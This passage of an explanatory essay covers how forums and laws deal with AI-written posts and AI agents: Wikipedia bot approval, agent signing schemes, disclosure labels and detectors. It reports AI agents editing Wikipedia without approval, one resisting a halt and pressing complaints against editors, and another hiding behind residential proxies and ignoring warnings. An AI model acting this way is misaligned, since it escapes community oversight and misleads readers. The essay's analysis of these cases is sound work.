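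The researchers generated the replies themselves, so the study can't show how often people post such replies. They also used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may be less likely to invent a personal history unless instructed to, as the Zurich researchers did on r/changemyview. Mittal and colleagues call blanket bans and mandatory disclosure impractical and would rather adapt each community's norms.

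People who want to judge posts by their content can fairly reply that the harm here comes from the lie, and that a community can forbid lying about experience directly. That seems right in principle, since someone who really did quit Suboxone and asked a model to fix their grammar has deceived nobody. But a moderator can't check a stranger's medical history, so a rule against invented experience is about as hard to enforce as a rule against AI text.

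The other argument for bans is that AI-written answers take longer to check than to generate. If a repair forum receives 200 of them a day and each takes ten minutes to check, it needs over 33 hours of expert work daily. A ban lets moderators delete an answer without finding out whether it is right.

But such a rule saves time only if recognising AI text is quicker than checking it, which was often true in 2022 and is less often true now. Mistaken accusations also waste time and reduce goodwill. In levkk's discussion, a commenter regretted writing a thoughtful reply to what they now considered a "clearly ai-written comment". The comment's author denied that it was AI-written.

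The same commenter had earlier made a better point about mistakes in posts. Readers can see what a person misunderstands from a mistake in their writing and explain it, but if a model wrote the post, they can't tell whether the poster is confused or just didn't proofread, so they don't know what to explain or to whom. Another user objected that whoever posts a text is responsible for its mistakes either way. That standard is sensible, but it works only if the poster comes back to answer.

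The best arguments on both sides are compatible with a strict rule for agents and a looser one for people. Moderators can't keep up with judging posts by their content at the volume an unattended agent can produce, and forbidding such agents doesn't stop a disabled or second-language writer from posting with a model's help. A person who edits with a model can still answer questions and has limited time to post. A repair forum could reasonably let people translate and polish their posts with AI, provided they check their claims and don't invent experience. Banning all AI editing makes more sense in forums where people come for the writing itself, such as r/WritingPrompts.

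### What a rule can do without enforcement

None of these communities can catch everyone who breaks its rule, and some catch very few. The rule may still be worth having, because many people who post AI text mean well. An AskHistorians moderator thought that some wanted to take part in a community they admired but didn't know enough to answer on their own. Seven of the 15 moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed said AI-written posts had become less common after they introduced rules, though nobody checked this independently.

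If 100 AI-written posts reach a forum each week, 80 from members who would respect a rule and 20 from a company selling heat pumps, a published ban could stop the 80 without any detection. It would not stop the 20, which moderators most want to remove, and some of the 80 may have been useful answers. Members of r/CryptoCurrency faced a similar trade-off. They first allowed partly AI-written posts if the author disclosed it, but many authors didn't and quality fell, so the community voted for a ban that also applied to those who had been honest.

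LessWrong addresses part of its policy directly to AI agents, because an agent built on a current model can read the rules and may follow them if its operator hasn't told it otherwise. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, a forum for simple explanations, doubted that rules would stop automated accounts because "Bots obviously don't read rules", which was a fair comment in 2023.

Readers can also uphold a norm that moderators can't enforce. On Hacker News, dang described how readers immediately put text that sounds like AI into a mental "low-status bucket". This gives people a reason to write their own posts even if nobody would ever remove AI-written ones, but it also penalises people whose own writing sounds like AI.

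A written rule helps moderators too. The maintainers of the programming language Rust adopted one for their main code repository in August 2026. Rust Blog's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) describes the earlier situation as a "wild west". Moderators had general permission to reject burdensome contributions but applied it inconsistently, and contributors had no published rules to read. A moderator can cite a written rule instead of arguing each case from scratch, and the contributor knows what to dispute. However, Stack Overflow's moderators already had a clear rule when they went on strike, and they disagreed with the company over what counted as proof.

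Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people who paste in text containing hidden traces of a chatbot. Anyone determined to break the rule on AI-written text can remove the traces, but newcomers unaware of the rule learn about it before saving their edit.

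## Approving agents in advance and holding their operators responsible

Rules on AI-written text apply only after someone has posted it. A community can step in earlier by requiring all automated accounts to have prior approval and a named person responsible for them. English Wikipedia has the longest-running system of this kind. It works well for service bots, but in March 2026 an AI agent published several articles without applying for approval.

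### How Wikipedia approves a bot

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, an editor who wants to run a program that repairs broken links, for example, must create a separate account for it, usually with a name ending in "Bot", and identify their own account prominently on the bot's page. They then file a public request that describes exactly what the bot will do and how often it will run, and links to discussions where other editors supported the task. Applicants should be editors in good standing with experience of similar work.

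Members of the Bot Approvals Group, volunteers who know how to write and run bots, usually allow a short trial. The operator reviews the edits and repairs any mistakes. If the trial goes well, the group approves the task and the account gets a "bot" flag. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes, where they would otherwise make other people's edits hard to find.

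Approval covers one task, and a completely new task usually needs a new request. The operator remains responsible for everything the bot does. They have to answer complaints promptly and shouldn't use the bot's account to do so. Many bots have a stop button that other editors can use, although the policy doesn't require one. If a bot keeps causing trouble, an administrator can block it, and any administrator can block an unapproved bot without discussion.

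Nobody in this process has to give their legal name. An operator who has edited for years under one username has a reputation to lose, which is usually enough to hold them responsible, but a stranger who opens an account for an agent on a repair forum has no such reputation.

The policy also keeps bots away from most work that requires judgement. An unsupervised bot normally isn't allowed to correct spelling, because an odd spelling might be part of a quotation. One exception is removing vandalism, where editors have agreed to accept a certain rate of mistakes. By one estimate from about 2015, bots removed half of all vandalism on Wikipedia. AI agents would mostly do the kind of work this rule excludes, such as writing prose and deciding which sources to trust.

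### Rambot and Lsjbot

Bots greatly expanded encyclopedias long before language models could write articles. In 2002, before the Bot Approvals Group existed, a program called rambot used US census tables to create about 30,000 articles on American towns, adding thousands a day. English Wikipedia had fewer than 100,000 articles at the time. Rambot's articles were short and formulaic, but editors gradually added local history and other details.

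Lsjbot did the same on a much larger scale. Its developer, Sverker Johansson, had edited Swedish Wikipedia by hand for four years before he began using bots in 2011. By January 2019, Lsjbot had created 9.5 million articles, mostly about living things and places. About a third were in Swedish, and most of the others were in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. By 2020, the Cebuano Wikipedia was the second largest, its ten most active editors were all bots, and Lsjbot had made over 24 million of its 29.5 million edits.

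Critics said the articles had little content. Johansson replied that articles written by hand mainly reflected the interests of young, white, male nerds. Both had a point. A short article on a river is useful to someone looking for that river, but ten volunteers who each checked 100 articles a day would need about 17 years to check the Cebuano ones. The Cebuano edition had too few editors to improve its bot-written articles the way English Wikipedia's editors had improved rambot's. Lsjbot later stopped creating articles in Swedish because, Johansson said, opinions there had shifted.

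Before approving a bot, a community should therefore consider how many people will maintain its output, as well as whether each item is accurate. Lsjbot's articles at least followed templates, so an editor who found a mistake in one could look for the same mistake in thousands of others. Editors can't do this when an agent writes every article differently.

### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an AI agent began editing English Wikipedia through a new account called TomWikiAssist. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of what followed. The agent wrote about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created articles, including one on Long Bets, a site for wagers about the distant future. That article was competent and might have passed a quick check. But volunteers review every new article, and on 6 March they flagged the writing as AI-generated. According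 to ForkLog, an editor called SecretSpectre noticed it first and contacted the account.

The account replied that it was an AI agent. It was built on Anthropic's model Claude and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without someone directing each step. It put a notice on its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its facts and sources. Ilyas Lebleu, who later proposed the stricter guideline on AI-written articles, blocked the account as an unapproved bot.

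Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk pages. Within a week, Lebleu asked the agent on its talk page what it had been for. It answered at length and named the person it said was its operator. In *The Interrogation*, a blog post dated 12 March, TomWikiAssist (2026) described how it had answered when asked who made the decisions. It wrote that the operator had set a general direction, but that it had chosen the articles itself and he hadn't reviewed the edits before they went live.

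An editor also tried to halt the agent directly. This seemed to work once but failed the second time, and the editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. The agent then posted a complaint about the editors' conduct, objecting to the attempts to halt it, an insulting word for robots and questions about its operator's identity. It couldn't file a formal complaint while blocked, so it asked uninvolved editors to consider filing one for it. It then lost access to its talk page too. In its blog post, the agent called the block fair but didn't mention the complaint.

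The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial firm. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that he told 404 Media he thought important things were missing from Wikipedia and the agent could do a decent job of adding them. He called the ban an overreaction. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so the blog is poor evidence of what an agent would do if left alone.

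On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had made AI-generated edits to various articles through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary home connections. It never declared itself an agent and ignored warnings. The account became inactive after the report, and an administrator blocked it.

### What the old rules missed

Wikipedia's bot rules focus on speed and volume. They normally allow at most 20 edits a minute, and they require approval for creating pages on a large scale, which editors have suggested means more than 25 or 50 pages. The Wikipedian reports that TomWikiAssist worked at a human pace, although the agent itself wrote that it had been "editing at scale". An agent that adds one article a day would be far below both thresholds.

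Administrators still had the authority to act, because the policy forbids any unapproved bot, however slow, but they had no easy way to notice one. Patrollers caught TomWikiAssist by its writing style, which an operator can change. One editor in a long discussion of AI agents said that Wikipedia would respond in the same way to an agent and to a person pretending to be one. That seems right for a block, but someone has to find and switch off a real agent, while a person can choose to stop.

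When the agent named its operator, it wasn't clear whether anyone had broken Wikipedia's strict rule against editors revealing each other's real identities, because software had revealed the name. The editors also couldn't tell whether the name was correct. Jacobs later confirmed it by talking to the press, but an agent could just as easily name a competitor or someone it had found online. A forum should treat such a name as unverified until the person confirms it from an account they already control. Wikipedia's normal process largely avoids this problem because the operator applies before the bot starts work.

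Under Wikipedia's policy, operators are responsible for their bots' edits whether or not they chose each one. So TomWikiAssist wasn't very convincing when it argued that it was neither quite a bot nor quite a person, and that Wikipedia had no role for something that made its own choices. The agent's promise to take responsibility meant little, since it had no reputation to lose and someone else could rewrite its code.

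### Tying an agent to someone answerable

Even a well-known company's agents can be hard to trace. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, said that agents it believed OpenAI operated had made undeclared edits to its wikis. *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that, according to the foundation, almost all the edits were tests and none were on pages the general public sees. *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026) reports that some were potentially malicious attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. The foundation had to run its own investigation to discover the edits, and it asked AI companies to at least make their systems easy for site owners to identify.

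A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that OpenAI confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after Reuters broke the story. So a forum can't count on operators, even large companies, to come forward.

Researchers and engineers have proposed several ways to make agents traceable. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, much as every aircraft has a registration number. A user account can't identify a single instance, because one user may run many. The company that deploys an agent could issue the identifier and attach information such as safety documents. A forum would check that the identifier was genuine and then look up that information.

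If each agent had its own identifier, a forum could block one misbehaving agent without blocking every customer of the same company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that identifiers could help sites recognise an agent that causes harm in several places. But someone could steal an identifier, and requiring them would be harder on a site that also serves people than on one meant only for agents, because an agent that leaves out its identifier looks like a person who never had one.

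*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes a way to prove who sent an agent. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create, like those on authenticated email. An identity provider, such as a company whose login works on many websites, issues a token that identifies the user. A second token identifies the agent. The user then signs a third token, which refers to the first two and gives the agent permission to act. This third token should also state when the permission ends or where a site can check whether the user has withdrawn it.

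Before accepting a post, the forum would check that the signatures were valid, the tokens matched and the permission covered posting. This would have helped with TomWikiAssist, because an agent would need a particular person's signature to prove that person had sent it. The check wouldn't help if the agent had access to its operator's secret key, or if the operator had registered with the identity provider under a false name.

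A dishonest operator can avoid the scheme by having the agent log in as a person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that agents often do this already through a web browser, and that outside services can't distinguish them from people. Existing login standards contribute to the problem. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth, a common standard for giving one service access to another, assumes that a person is there to consent and that permission goes to a single program. An agent, though, may work overnight and pass tasks to other agents. With unmodified OAuth, operators tend to let the agent reuse their own login or give it a key with far too many permissions.

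Engineers have made the most practical progress with signed web requests. The IETF has a working group on this called Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The agent's provider creates a secret key and publishes the matching public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request it sends to a website and includes that address.
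3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can limit, allow or block everything signed under that address.

Nobody has to approve the provider first, so a hobbyist can use the system as easily as Google can. For the same reason, a valid signature shows only that whoever signed the request holds a key published at that address. As with signed email, it doesn't identify the operator or show that the agent is harmless. An operator with a bad record can move to a new address. Meunier and Major say they designed the system for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents.

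The draft's basic signature also doesn't cover the text of a post. Anyone who captured a signed request could reuse its signature to post different text on the same site under the agent's name until the signature expired, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. An agent can prevent this by adding a digest, a short code computed from the text, and signing that too. The draft makes the digest optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, but a forum that accepts posts from agents should require it.

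| Proposal | Who issues the key or identifier | What a forum checks | What a liar can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers for AI systems | The company that deploys the agent, most likely | That the identifier is genuine, and what its record contains | Leave it out or steal another agent's |
| Signed delegation | An identity provider vouches for the user, who signs the permission | That the tokens match and the permission is still valid | Have the agent log in as a person, or register under a false name |
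| Signed web requests | The agent's provider creates its own key | That the signature matches the key at the stated address | Send unsigned requests or move to a new address |

In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale. Identifiers and signed delegation are still proposals, while signed requests are further along. IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page previously listed only drafts by individuals, but by 1 September 2026 the working group had adopted Meunier and Major's draft. It is not yet a finished standard, and this version expires in March 2027. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026), describes a public card on which a provider can state an agent's purpose and expected request rate.

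### Why an operator would register

Registration works only for operators who are willing to register, and some well-meaning ones don't realise they should. Libera.Chat, a chat network, forbids bots from joining a channel without permission from the channel's operators. Its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that people kept deploying AI agents anyway, and that several had sent emails suggesting they thought the policy didn't apply to their software. The meeting decided against listing banned programs by name, because agents and their operators tend to assume that anything not on such a list is exempt. It favoured a visible tag for bots that post AI-generated messages, but postponed that decision and possible changes to the AI policy until January 2027.

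Operators who do understand the rules will compare what they gain by registering with what they gain by hiding. A simple version of that comparison is that registering pays if

D > (1 − p)U − pL

Here D is the value of a declared agent to its operator, U is the value of an undeclared agent that isn't caught, p is the chance that the forum catches an undeclared agent, and L is the operator's loss if it does. The formula assumes that a caught agent is worth nothing to its operator.

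Suppose a heat pump company values a month of undeclared answers on a repair forum at $100. Declared answers are worth $20, because readers discount them, and replacing a banned account costs $10. Registering is then more profitable only if the forum would catch an undeclared agent more than 73 percent of the time. If the forum instead bans the company and all its accounts, which costs the company $200, the threshold drops to 27 percent. If the forum also makes declared agents worth $60, it drops to 13 percent. These amounts are invented, but they show why a forum that isn't very good at catching agents needs both a benefit for declaring them and a penalty for hiding them.

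On English Wikipedia, D is close to zero for an agent that writes articles, since the guideline forbids AI-written ones. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, told AFP in June 2026 that AI wasn't trustworthy enough to play a direct role in editing. The ban may well be right for an encyclopedia, but it leaves an operator like Jacobs with no approval to apply for. The two cases in March also gave operators little reason to be honest, because administrators blocked both agents and the news named the operator of the one that had declared itself.

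A repair forum could give declared agents a higher posting limit, a section where members can ask for an agent's answer, and a chance to correct mistakes before a ban. It could also run trials like Wikipedia's, but if an expert needs ten minutes to check an answer, a trial of 20 answers would take over three hours. The results may not last either, because an agent can behave differently after its supplier updates the model, whereas a link-repair bot keeps doing what it did in its trial until someone changes its code. The forum would need to repeat part of the trial after each major update, and an operator could pay a fee or deposit towards the work.

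Penalties are harder to arrange, because a forum can most easily punish operators who have identified themselves. A forum might block all signed requests from a company after one of the company's agents misbehaves, much as Usenet's administrators cut off whole providers. But if the forum still accepts unsigned requests, the company can get its agents back in by no longer signing. The forum would do better to treat undeclared agents more harshly than declared ones for the same mistake, and to let operators who admit to running an agent apply for approval.

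## Disclosure: labels, the laws that require them, and compliance

An agent that signs its requests identifies itself to a forum's software, but people reading its posts can't see the signature, so they need a label. For example, a homeowner looking for help with a heat pump can ignore "That fixed it, thanks" if a label shows that the comment came from an agent, which has never owned a heat pump.

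"Made with AI" can mean at least three things. The account may be automated, whatever it posts. A model may have written the text, even though a person posted it. Or the author may have used AI somewhere in the work, perhaps only to find a wiring diagram before writing the answer by hand. Readers who worry that a poster's experience is invented care most about whether the account is automated. Those who want to hear a person's own voice care whether a model wrote the text. Hardly any reader needs to know that AI helped find a wiring diagram, provided the author checked it.

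It also matters who attaches the label, because they know different things.

| Who attaches the label | What they know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The author or operator | How they made the post | They can lie or say nothing |
| The platform | How the account behaves and how the text reads | It has to guess the rest |
| The company whose model wrote the text | That its model produced it | The mark can disappear when someone copies or rewords the text |

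### Reddit's [App] label

Reddit labels automated accounts. Steve Huffman, the chief executive, announced the policy on 25 March 2026 in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Developers register their automated accounts, and Reddit labels those built with its own tools "Developer Platform App" and other permitted ones "App". Reddit had previously labelled the content that some of these accounts posted, but Help Net Security reports that on 31 March it began putting the label on the account's profile instead.

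Reddit identified some automated accounts itself and notified them. It also offered a possible bounty to developers who registered before the end of June. Registration gives Reddit a way to contact the developer, but readers learn only that the account is automated.

Social Media Today quotes Huffman as telling users, "If you see that label, you know you're interacting with a machine", but PPC Land points out that a moderator who runs a small script from their own account could get the label even if they type every comment themselves. Reddit encourages such people to open a separate account for the script.

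Reddit's label doesn't cover AI-written text that a person posts. According to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, Reddit conceded in its post that such text "can feel off" but argued that voting and moderation can deal with it. Reddit also doesn't label harmful bots, because it tries to remove them, and it removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day. If an unlabelled account looks automated, Reddit may ask for confirmation that a person is behind it.

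Only automated accounts that follow the rules get the label, so the University of Zurich's covert accounts would not have had one. The label helps readers recognise a bot that posts reminders or removes spam, and it gives an honest operator an approved way to run an agent, but readers already had little to fear from those accounts.

### The EA Forum stops asking authors

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In its first policy on AI writing, the forum asked authors to disclose at the top of a post if a model had drafted the text. On 3 July 2026, it abandoned that approach and began labelling posts automatically.

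The EA Forum (2026) said that disclosure had failed in two ways. People who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, added disclosures that nobody had asked for. Some low-effort AI-written posts also opened with a statement that the author had substantially edited the text and endorsed it. The moderators gave no figures, so we can't tell which problem was bigger, but the false statements seem worse because they made careless posts look careful.

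One member blamed the over-disclosure on the site's warning box, which he said had started "scaring people" into reporting every use of AI. He only wanted to know whether a model had written large parts of the post, but had to read a sentence about copyediting first. Other members suggested a colour code or a very short label that readers could expand.

Under the new policy, software runs each post through Pangram, a commercial detector, and sorts it into one of four bands, from no label to "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators had already used Pangram privately to settle doubtful cases and found it "remarkably accurate". They chose broad bands to avoid depending on exact scores, and set the thresholds so that posts with a little AI writing would often get no label. Authors who disagree with a label can appeal to the moderators.

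Authors can see their label before they publish by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. This is fair to people who write their own text and don't want to be surprised by a label. It also lets anyone who wants to hide AI writing test drafts for free, having a model reword them until the label disappears.

The policy exempts comments and short posts from labeling, although the forum would still like authors to disclose AI use in them. This is reasonable for a site built around long essays. But on a repair forum, nearly every answer is a comment, and agents on Moltbook also mostly post comments. A repair forum that copied this policy unchanged would label questions but not agents' answers.

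Members also disagreed about what to label. One argued that the label wouldn't apply to someone who copies a model's mistaken reasoning in their own words, but would penalise someone who checks everything and then lets a model draft the text. Another replied that labels should disclose whose words readers are reading, because readers can judge an argument for themselves but can't tell from the page who wrote it. The reply is convincing for a forum where people come to talk to each other. For someone with a broken heat pump, the first member's worry about unchecked research is probably more important, and detectors of AI writing can't help with that.

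### Why authors keep quiet

People often trust an author less after the author discloses using AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments that showed this. Participants judged a person or an organisation that had done some task, such as grading students' work or designing an advertisement. Those who saw a disclosure that AI had helped consistently reported less trust than those who didn't. Trust fell by about 16 percent among students when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, by about 18 percent among investors when a company disclosed using it in advertising, and by about 20 percent among clients when a graphic designer disclosed using it.

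Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the disclosure was reworded, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Participants who learned about the AI use from someone else lost more trust than those who were told by the person who used it. Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to a loss of legitimacy, because people see AI use as a departure from how someone is supposed to do the job.

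The participants weren't reading answers on a forum, so the percentages may not apply there. Attitudes have probably also changed as more people use AI themselves. But members of the EA Forum described the same problem. One thought that a compulsory notice at the top implied "this is kind of bad", and that authors might change how they worked to avoid the notice, even if it made their posts worse. The policy's author agreed that making AI drafting "slightly costlier" had been part of the aim, though he expected the policy to make few posts worse.

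An author who cares only about how readers receive a post should disclose if

pL > d

Here d is what the author loses by disclosing, p is the chance that someone exposes an author who doesn't disclose, and L is what the author loses if exposed. This is a simpler version of an operator's choice about whether to register an agent.

Suppose an AI-written answer would get 20 upvotes if readers believed a person wrote it, but only 16 if it were labeled as AI-written. These numbers are invented, but the one-fifth drop is in line with the largest of the three drops in trust.

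| What happens to an author who is exposed | Loss, in upvotes | Disclosure is better if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|
| Readers trust the answer a bit less than if the author had admitted it | 6 | 67% |
| Moderators delete the answer | 20 | 20% |
| Moderators delete the answer and ban an account with 60 upvotes | 80 | 5% |

The threat of a ban gives a regular member reason to disclose even if the chance of exposure is small. It does much less to deter someone with a new account, who has no upvotes to lose beyond those on the answer itself. This may be why the EA Forum saw both too much disclosure and too little. Members with reputations to protect reported trivial uses of AI to avoid accusations of hiding something, while people with little to lose risked not disclosing.

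A forum can encourage disclosure by raising the penalty for hiding AI use or the chance of being caught, but a larger penalty also makes a false accusation more harmful. It is safer to reduce the disadvantages of disclosing. A small badge on the post would probably disadvantage the author less than a warning at the top, and moderators could promise not to treat labelled posts more harshly than others. However, some forums want the label to discourage AI writing. If authors attach the labels themselves, a label that disadvantages them more also gives them more reason not to disclose. Automatic labels avoid this conflict as long as the detector works, since an author gains nothing by not disclosing.

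### The laws

Legal penalties can also discourage people from hiding AI use. Suppose an agent joins a hi-fi forum and argues that expensive loudspeaker cables make no difference to the sound. It has nothing to sell and doesn't mention that it is an agent. California, the European Union and China have all passed disclosure rules, but they treat this agent very differently.

**California.** The state's bot disclosure act took effect on 1 July 2019. It defines a bot as an automated online account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person". *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. This applies only if the user's purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence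 a vote in an election. A user who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable.

The act doesn't cover the hi-fi agent, because the agent is neither selling anything nor trying to influence an election, and a forum upvote doesn't count as a vote in an election. If a cable manufacturer ran the agent to promote its products, the act could apply, but a prosecutor would have to prove the manufacturer's intent. *Siri, Who Are You* (2018), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the act mentions no penalty and gives individuals no right to sue under it. State lawyers would probably have to use California's general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

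Assembly Member Lori Wilson proposed a much broader rule in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would have covered any bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, whatever it talked about. The person using the bot would have had to make sure that it disclosed what it was in its first message and answered truthfully if anyone asked, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The bill would have applied to the hi-fi agent, but a committee held it back on 29 August 2025, and it went no further that session.

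The main legal objection came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which argued that requiring every bot to identify itself violates the right to free speech. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of the bill, called this debatable. It argued that an agent's words have a weaker connection to any person's speech than a scripted program's do, and that the bill did not restrict what a bot could say once it had disclosed that it was a bot. The bill's sponsor agreed to limit it to bots that communicate autonomously. That change might have exempted the Zurich accounts, because a researcher approved every comment. The analysis discusses the 2019 act at length but mentions no case brought under it.

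**The European Union.** Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides the work between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into use under their own name, and deployers, who use one. Three of its duties matter for forums:

- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
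- Providers must mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate in a way that software can read. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt.
- Deployers must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They don't have to if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The first duty comes closest to covering the hi-fi agent. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* (2026) gives bots in social media comment sections as an example. It adds that if a provider can't be confident that an agent will avoid contact with people, the agent has to disclose what it is wherever such contact is reasonably foreseeable. Contact with people is always foreseeable on a public forum. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an agent acting autonomously must also disclose on whose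 behalf it acts, which few forums have managed to require.

This rule might still not apply to the hi-fi agent or its user. Stephenson Harwood notes that the interaction has to happen in real time or close to it, and an agent that checks a forum twice a day may not qualify. The duty falls on the agent's provider, so a user who tells the agent to pose as a retired sound engineer hasn't necessarily broken the rule. However, someone who modifies a system and puts it into use under their own name can become its provider.

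The duty to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest is even less likely to apply. It covers subjects such as politics, public health and consumer safety, so a post about a dangerous refrigerant leak might count, but one about loudspeaker cables almost certainly doesn't. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also confirm that people who use AI for a personal, non-professional activity aren't deployers. Platforms that only host what others post aren't deployers either, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve any marking. An ordinary member who pastes in a chatbot's answer therefore has no duty under Article 50 to label it, and neither does the forum.

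Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. It gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start adding hidden marks to what those systems generate, but didn't delay the other duties. On 10 June, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out practical steps for marking and labelling. Ropes & Gray explain that companies can use the code to show compliance with those duties, but it doesn't cover the duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI.

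It's also unclear whether labels must cover what an agent does as well as what it writes. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* argues that the law probably requires labels on agents' web requests and browser actions, because people could mistake artificial likes and shares for human opinion. This would matter a lot on a site like Digg, where votes decide what readers see. But most forums show only vote totals, so labeling each automated vote would help readers only if the site counted those votes separately.

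Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement. They have had only four months to enforce the rules, and the deadline for marking the output of older systems passed this week, so it's too early to tell how strict they will be. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

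**China.** In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September. Companies that generate content must add a hidden label to the file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible label as well, including on text that imitates a person's writing. People who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. Platforms must check for hidden labels and warn readers about content that is AI-generated or that they suspect is.

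The topic of the post makes no difference, so whoever posted the hi-fi agent's comments on a Chinese forum would have to declare them as AI-generated. The forum would also have to label them if it found signs of AI. The measures forbid people to remove or forge labels, but set no fines and leave punishment to existing laws. In April 2025, before the measures took effect, the Cyberspace Administration began a three-month campaign against misuse of AI, including missing labels and the use of AI to run large numbers of fake accounts.

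China's rules cover the most, but they require platforms to inspect everything people post, and the agency in charge also censors the internet. A platform that faces punishment for leaving out a label has good reason to add too many.

| | Does the hi-fi agent need a label? | Who would have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| California | No, unless it is trying to sell something or influence an election | The person using it |
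| European Union | Probably, if its replies count as direct interaction | The provider of the agent |
| China | Yes | The company that generates the text, the person who posts it and the platform |

None of these laws does much about operators nobody can find. A company that sells agents in Europe can be identified and fined, but someone who runs a downloaded model from home and tells it to deny being an AI is very unlikely to be punished, whatever the maximum fine. The laws will probably have the most effect on the default settings of commercial agents, which is still useful because many operators never change them.

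### When there is no label

Once readers are used to seeing labels on some posts, they may trust unlabeled posts more than they should. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found something similar with false news in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In one of their experiments, people who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8 percent of false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share 16.1 percent of those and 36.2 percent of the false headlines without one. Participants seem to have assumed that someone had checked the headlines that had no warning.

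A forum's readers could make the same mistake. Suppose 100 accounts answer questions on a repair forum, 30 of them are agents, and 20 of those carry a label. Of the 80 unlabelled accounts, 70 belong to people, so a reader with no other information should be 87.5 percent confident that an unlabelled account belongs to a person, up from 70 percent before the labels. Some of the extra trust is therefore justified, but a reader who takes a missing label as proof will be wrong about one unlabelled account in eight, and the operators of those ten agents chose to hide them.

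Reddit's approach encourages this mistake. According to Help Net Security, Reddit aims to help users understand that they are dealing with a person unless a label indicates otherwise, yet it asks only a few suspicious accounts to prove they are human. The EA Forum's bands have a milder version of the problem, because its moderators deliberately leave some partly AI-written posts unlabelled.

In Pennycook and colleagues' study, the effect disappeared when they also marked true headlines as verified. A forum could similarly distinguish accounts it has checked from those it knows nothing about, but it would first need a good way to check them. Until then, it could state next to every label that unlabeled accounts may also be automated. This statement will help less if most posts come to carry a label, because readers may stop noticing it.

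## Detecting AI-written text and its limits

If a post isn't labelled as AI-written, a forum can run it through a detector, a program that estimates from the text whether a language model wrote it. Detectors have improved a lot since 2023. The best commercial ones now very rarely flag a long human-written text by mistake, but they can miss most of what some new models write. Short comments, which make up most of a repair forum, give detectors much less evidence.

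### How detectors work

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it mostly picks tokens that are likely to come next. Its text therefore tends to look predictable to other language models. The simplest detectors measure this. They run a text through a language model, record the probability P that the model gave each token, and take an average:

score = (log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₙ) / n

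Here n is the number of tokens. The detector flags the text if the score is above a threshold. After "The crankcase heater keeps the compressor's oil", a model would give "warm" a high probability. Text by a writer who often chooses less obvious words gets a lower score. Many studies report perplexity instead, which is low when a text is predictable.

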